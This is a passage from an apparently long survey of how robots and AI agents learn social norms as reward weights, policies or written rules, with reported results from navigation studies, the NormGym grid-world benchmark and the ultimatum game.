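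This protects any norm that the demonstrators share, including a bad one. If both demonstrators had crowded the people they passed, no later answer could have taught the agent to keep its distance. All the answers in these tests came from programs, and replacing a tenth of them with random ones made the results much worse. MORAL also needs a single person to decide how to balance several people's norms.

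### Groups within a society

A learner can sort people into groups and learn one list of weights for each group, rather than one for everybody or one for each person. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume that members of a society agree on what a value such as comfort means but differ in how much they care about it. They call the shared measures of the values a *grounding*. Each group has its own weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

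The program alternates between two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best explain that person's choices, then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new groups. It is also designed to keep the groups' preferences distinct, because with enough groups each person could have a group of their own.

In a survey, 388 people in Switzerland each made nine choices between two train routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. One list of weights for everyone matched 80.7 per cent of the choices, and three lists matched 84.5 per cent.

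| Group | People, on average | Main weights | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | Fewer business trips |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 23% on business, against 9% overall |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 16% shopping, against 8% overall |

The program formed the groups without using the purpose of the trips, so these differences are some evidence that the groups are real. The better fit is weaker evidence, because assigning each person to whichever of three lists best matches their nine choices would improve the fit somewhat even if everyone had the same weights and sometimes chose carelessly.

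The data also can't show that travellers agree about comfort, because the researchers defined it for them. A route counted as more comfortable than another if it had fewer changes and less time between trains. If it was better on only one of these, the program could rank the two routes either way. This happened in 28 per cent of cases, and the researchers suspect that the resulting rankings accounted for preferences other than comfort. With a single group, the program put practically all the weight on "comfort".

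In a supplementary test, one unrestricted neural network, trained as if all 388 people were a single person, matched 96.4 per cent of the choices. It did much better than dividing people into three groups, though some of this may be overfitting, and the network no longer had recognizable measures of time, cost and comfort. Some apparent disagreement about weights may therefore come from features that describe everybody's reasons too crudely.

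In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to sequences of actions and learn a policy for each group. They ask each simulated person which of two routes is better overall and which is better for each value. Asking real people both questions would help show whether they disagree about what comfort means or about how important it is.

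### When weights are not the only difference

New weights can't represent a distinction that the features don't make. Suppose two communities both say they dislike people coming too close, but one expects a distance of one metre and the other expects two. The robot's feature for being near a person is 1 within one metre and 0 beyond it. When the robot passes someone in the second community at 1.5 metres, the feature is 0, so no weight on it will make the robot move away.

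People may also care about something missing from the list of features. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes that telling individual drivers' preferences apart may require more expressive features than describing driving in general, and it learns additional features along with the weights. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues against forcing a person's corrections into known features that don't match them, and it learns rewards without predefined features. This approach loses the advantage of having only k weights to estimate.

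Some preferences don't divide naturally into features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't otherwise care about a ball's size, colour or bounce. A learner could fit weights on these properties and then wrongly predict that the person would like other balls that resemble footballs. Similarly, about half the participants in the study of calibrated features wanted their own variations on how context should change a feature.

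If even the best weights explain a newcomer's choices poorly, as with the nurse who avoided sleeping patients, the robot should ask about features before asking more about weights.

### Choosing whose norms to follow

A robot that has learned everyone's weights still has to decide what to do in a building they share. Averaging the keep-right and keep-left weights gives (0, −5, −2), a norm that nobody follows, under which the robot has no reason to choose one side over the other. Members of both communities would probably prefer a robot that kept consistently to either side.

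Separate weights for each user avoid this problem when a language model answers each person separately, but not when one robot's route affects everyone in the corridor. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods alone can't settle which values an agent should have.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe the main positions as *welfare functions*, rules that rank outcomes by how well everyone does. A utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of people's benefits, an egalitarian rule maximizes the benefit of whoever is worst off, and the Nash rule maximizes the product. If everyone is equally content with either side of the corridor, the three rules have nothing to disagree about. They can disagree when an arrangement benefits some people more than others. Suppose a hospital robot can make its rounds early or late,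 or toss a coin each day:

| Rounds | Benefit to staff | Benefit to patients | Sum | Smaller benefit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each rule selects a different arrangement, and learning the weights more accurately wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The first two rules also require the groups' benefits to be on a common scale, which choices alone don't provide. If the patients' benefits were three times as large, late rounds would have the highest sum, at 8 against 7 for early rounds. The coin toss would still have the highest product, although the product depends on what counts as zero benefit for each group.

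Putting people's rewards on a common scale is a technical step, but it can determine how much each person counts. MORAL divides each learned reward by the total that its demonstrator's policy achieves, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make each group's weights add up to 1. Both methods are reasonable for learning, but anyone who used the resulting numbers to settle a conflict between groups would also need a moral argument for the scale.

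Robots whose designers chose different rules can also fail to cooperate with each other. In Stastny and colleagues' simulated games, agents that could act on more than one welfare function cooperated significantly more than agents committed to one. But an agent that accepts whatever norm its partner insists on is easy to exploit, because the partner can insist on the norm that most benefits the partner. An agent that refuses to adapt is harder to exploit but will sometimes miss agreements that would have benefited both.

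## How well do learned norms hold up when tested in new surroundings?

A learner can carry a norm into a new environment as a policy, as weights on features of the state, or as a sentence such as "leave by the left door". Researchers have tried all three but have rarely compared them directly.

### Weights learned from pedestrians

In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) used weighted features and maximum-entropy learning, adapted to smooth paths, to model how several people walk past one another. Five of their features measure travel time, acceleration, speed, closeness to other people and closeness to obstacles. Closeness to a person is one divided by the squared distance, so a second spent one metre from someone counts four times as much as a second at two metres.

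Another feature records the side on which people pass. As two walkers pass head-on, the line from one to the other turns through about half a circle, anticlockwise if both keep right and clockwise if both keep left. The feature adds up these angles. Its value doesn't change if the whole building is rotated, and it is the same for both walkers, so both can follow the norm at once.

Kretzschmar and colleagues tested their model on new encounters, but only in the places where it had been trained. They learned weights from 81 encounters among four people in a test room, and separately from 71 encounters at a hotel entrance. In each place they trained the model on four fifths of the encounters and predicted the rest, with smaller errors than three other methods. Ten people then watched animations and judged whether the walkers were real. They took 68 per cent of the model's animations for human,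 against 40 and 35 per cent for two of the other methods, and recognized 79 per cent of the real ones.

The researchers also used the model to drive a robotic wheelchair through an office. In one run, the corridor contained an obstacle missing from the robot's map, and an oncoming pedestrian insisted on the side the robot had planned to use. The robot recalculated, gave way and passed on the other side. A single run can't show how often this works, and the researchers made the task easier by assuming that the robot knew where each pedestrian was heading.

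### Robots that keep the policy

Researchers still use inverse reinforcement learning for this problem. For example, *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward from a few expert demonstrations in photorealistic simulated rooms. But several recent projects learn only a policy, and a designer sets any norm weights by hand for training.

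*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) penalizes the robot for coming within half a metre of a person. The robot trains in seven simulated scenarios and is tested in others. The pedestrians' behaviour also changes, since they ignore the robot during training but react to it in the tests. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces a single limit with graded zones around each person. This reward gave the best overall results on social measures in simulations of a corridor and of a circle where everyone crosses at once. However, the study compared different rewards and did not compare performance in familiar and unfamiliar places.

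In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of transfer. They turned ordinary walking videos into training environments that contain only two kinds of information: where the robot can go and how nearby people move. The policy succeeded in 81.2 per cent of trials in an independent simulator, compared with 75.0 per cent for the best alternative. It also succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a real robot without further training. As with Robby's move from the store to the factory yard, the policy probably transferred well because its inputs leave out most of what differs between places.

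*SocialNav* (2025) reports trials with a four-legged robot at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, 20 in each. Its success rate was 85 per cent, against 62.5 and 50 per cent for two other methods. (The middle figure can't be a plain share of 60 trials, since that would be 37.5 of them.)

A success rate of this kind is weak evidence that a robot follows norms, because a robot can reach its goal even if it cuts off everyone on the way. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, asked people to rate recorded robot movements and trained a program to predict the ratings. They started with 4,427 movements and ended up with 4,402 rated ones. Only 182 of the original 4,427 came from real robots, so the program has mostly learned to predict how people rate simulated robots.

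### Fifty arbitrary norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates norms from tasks more cleanly. A newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, where six to ten agents are already active. Its task is to reach a place, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave. The community also has a hidden norm, such as "leave only by the bottom door" or "move only on even-numbered turns". Li and colleagues invented 50 arbitrary norms so that a language model couldn't recall them from its training. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see for one turn.

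The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision it causes and 20 for each violation:

R = R_task − 20 × (1 if the move breaks the norm, 0 otherwise)

This is Ho and colleagues' formula with a single feature. The newcomer is told the weight and has to find out what the feature is.

Learning takes place in the café and lasts 200 steps. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. After each step, a language model writes its current description of the norm, and the last version stays fixed for the tests. Three test episodes take place in the café and three in a layout new to the model, such as a bank or a library. In every episode, the shortest route would break the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

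| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, image-style network | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller language models scored between 0 and 4 per cent. The best human performance was 88 per cent in both places, but this figure uses the best result for each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the task but doesn't measure how well they usually do.

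GPT-5.6 Sol had much more trouble learning the norm than applying it in a new layout. Of the 150 episodes in each condition, it failed 14 in the café when it was told the norm. It failed 70 more when it had to learn the norm, and another five when the layout was also new.

The small overall loss in new surroundings is the net result of larger changes in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 25 successes out of 36 to 16 on norms about where an agent may go, but improved on two other kinds of norm. The new layouts also made the test easier, because every building had doors and seats that the model could identify from a written description. The written norm may not account for all of the successes, since the model could still watch the other agents during the tests, and all of them now obeyed the norm.

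The reinforcement learners had a million steps of practice for each norm, 5,000 times as many as the language models, and stored what they learned as a policy. Their poor results in new layouts came mainly from difficulty with the task itself, rather than with the norms. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the simple network completed 100 per cent of its task in the café but only 23.7 per cent elsewhere, because it had learned to get around only that café. With the penalties, both networks spent about 55 per cent of their steps in the café tests waiting, which avoids violations even if a network hasn't understood the norm.

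#### Why the norms were hard to learn

The language models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from watching agents behave correctly. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment and kept the belief until it was punished itself. Every real violation draws a red cross, so one unpunished move should have been enough to refute the belief.

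The models' final statements also contained rules that nobody had enforced. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's statements, 43 per cent were spurious, and another 29 per cent only repeated the instructions. In one case it correctly described how to queue, but added a required exit route and areas to avoid. A spurious rule has the same effect as a nonzero weight on an irrelevant feature. It may make no difference in the café but force a long detour in the library.

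Copying the other agents doesn't seem to explain the successes. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the norms. Its performance dropped on the other two, which forbade using a door, and in one case it treated the pauses as a rule about queueing and right of way.

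Training helped a little. A small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, was trained on 33 of the norms and tested on the other 17. Its joint success rose from 0 to at most 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes). It got much better at the training exercises themselves; for example, its accuracy in judging whether a move broke an unfamiliar norm rose from 53 to 80 per cent. But it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others.

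### What would a learner of weights need to record?

The four families of norms that Li and colleagues used show what features a learner would need if it learned norms by weighting features. Li and colleagues did not test such a learner, or a rule learner like Oldenburg and Tan's.

| Family | Example | What a feature has to record | Claude Opus 5, café / new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Leave only by the left door | The kind of place the agent enters | 69.4% / 69.4% |
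| Procedure (11) | Never move on two turns in a row | The action, the clock or the agent's own past | 48.5% / 54.5% |
| Coordination (16) | Queue one step to the right, then straight back from the counter | Position relative to the counter and to the others in the queue | 66.7% / 54.2% |
| Allocation (11) | Orange shirts leave left, green at the bottom, blue right | Group, door and who is already where | 30.3% / 24.2% |

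The access norms fit θ·φ(s) directly, with one negative weight on a forbidden place. The procedure norms need a feature of the action or some memory in the state, such as the record of unpaid goods in the shop. For the queues, a feature based on column number would again fail in another building, so the feature has to describe position relative to the counter.

The shirt norm needs nine interaction features, one for each pair of group and door, and the learner has to see members of all three groups leave.

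A test would overstate such a learner's ability if the designer put all 50 norms on the feature list. The learner could then strike out every norm that an unpunished move contradicts, so the test would measure the designer's list more than the learner. A fair list would contain general facts about doors, seats, turns and neighbours, and the learner would have to find the right combination.

### Social principles as terms in a reward

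Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, looked for norms in a game where one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both want to cross the same point first. Changing speed loses points, going first earns 50, and a collision carries a large penalty for both players. From 3,456 rounds between people, they identified three principles that distinguish good rounds from bad ones: it becomes clear early who will go first, one player claims priority while the other yields, and the player who starts with an advantage in position or speed tends to go first.

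They mainly put these principles into prompts for language models, then trained small, fast networks to imitate the models' decisions. In real-time games with 24 new participants, the network trained with the principles earned a joint score nearly four times that of a network trained without them, and 43 per cent higher than that of pairs of people. But its score was only 12 per cent higher than that of a network trained from a prompt that simply gave priority to avoiding collisions.

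A supplementary experiment puts the principles into the reward of a reinforcement learner:

r = r_base + 0.010 · ΔW/100 − 0.010 · max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 · |S − 90|/90

ΔW is the change in the players' expected combined points. E is the uncertainty about the outcome, added up since the start of the round. S is the sum of two angles, one for each player, that measure how far each favours the other. Each angle runs from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism, so S is near 90° when one player claims priority and the other yields. Yang and colleagues set the weights by trying out combinations, not by inferring them from behaviour.

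By the end of training, the agent with the extra terms had a collision probability of about 0.05, against 0.15 for the agent without them. It also had the highest scores of ten programs in a tournament. Yang and colleagues also changed several other weights and doubled the one on collisions, from 0.015 to 0.030, although they write that the comparison isolates the effect of the social norms. At a collision probability of 0.15, the doubling adds a penalty of about 0.002 per step, which is similar to the 0.003 or so that the term for S adds at the value where the agent without the extra terms settled. The formula has no separate term for the third principle.

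The tournament varied starting positions and speeds at random but always used the same crossing, so some of the terms would need adjusting in other settings. The threshold of 5.27, for example, suits rounds of about six seconds. In a 20-second encounter in a long corridor, the accumulated uncertainty would exceed that threshold even if one of two outcomes had been 95 per cent certain throughout. The map with smaller squares had the same problem, but with steps instead of seconds.

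Yang and colleagues also trained programs to copy human play. None of them matched the agents with the principles. The program that copied only the best rounds did worse than those that copied a wider range, probably because its examples didn't show how to recover from a bad start. The researchers conclude that imitation can't capture the logic of coordination. Their results support this for copied policies, but they did not try inverse reinforcement learning, and they found the three principles in recordings of the same games.

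### When a sentence meets a new subject

Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Social Contract AI*, changed the subject matter instead of the place. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide an amount and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Copies of GPT-4 played the members of a group who all followed one policy, such as "be selfish when making offers". Another copy watched the games and described in words a policy that would match the group's.

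After one revision, its offers were close to the group's. In mixed groups, it settled on one of the policies, with a probability roughly equal to that policy's share of the group. But when it had learned a selfish policy from games about dollars and then had to divide grams of medicine, its offers became much more generous. The written policy was the same, but the altruistic starting tendency the researchers had given it now strongly influenced its offers.

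They count this as a failure to generalize. It could also be a reasonable reading of the norm, since people who haggle over money may not think the same rule applies to medicine. A learner with a negative weight on the share it gives away would have made the same selfish offer in both cases, because the weight applies whatever is being divided. That would be better only if the group's norm also covers medicine, and the games about dollars contained no evidence about whether it does. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may follow a written policy more closely.

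### Comparing the three forms

| Form | Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Networks in Li and colleagues | Layout | 8.0% to 2.0%, and 12.7% to 2.0% |
| Policy with simplified inputs | Wang and colleagues | Simulator, then a real robot | 81.2%, then 19 of 20 trials |
| Weights | Kretzschmar and colleagues | New encounters in the same places | Smaller errors than three other methods |
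| Sentence | Claude Opus 5 in Li and colleagues | Layout | 55.3% to 51.3% |
| Sentence | Fränken and colleagues | Dollars to medicine | Selfish offers became generous |

The rows don't amount to a ranking, because the language models started the café test with a great deal of knowledge about doors and queues, while the networks started with none. The difference between 51.3 and 2.0 per cent therefore reflects much more than the choice between a sentence and a policy. The two policy rows differ from each other at least as much, apparently because of their inputs. The courtyard experiment with people is still the closest thing to a test of weights in a new layout.

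*NormGym* also doesn't test the situation in which weights should be most useful, where an agent has to trade off a norm against another norm or goal. A newcomer told to "leave by the left door" doesn't know how long a detour the norm is worth, but doesn't need to, because a violation loses 20 points and taking fewer steps can save at most 10. In the hall with two routes, by contrast, the robot could not have chosen a route from the sentences "keep right" and "keep clear of people" alone.
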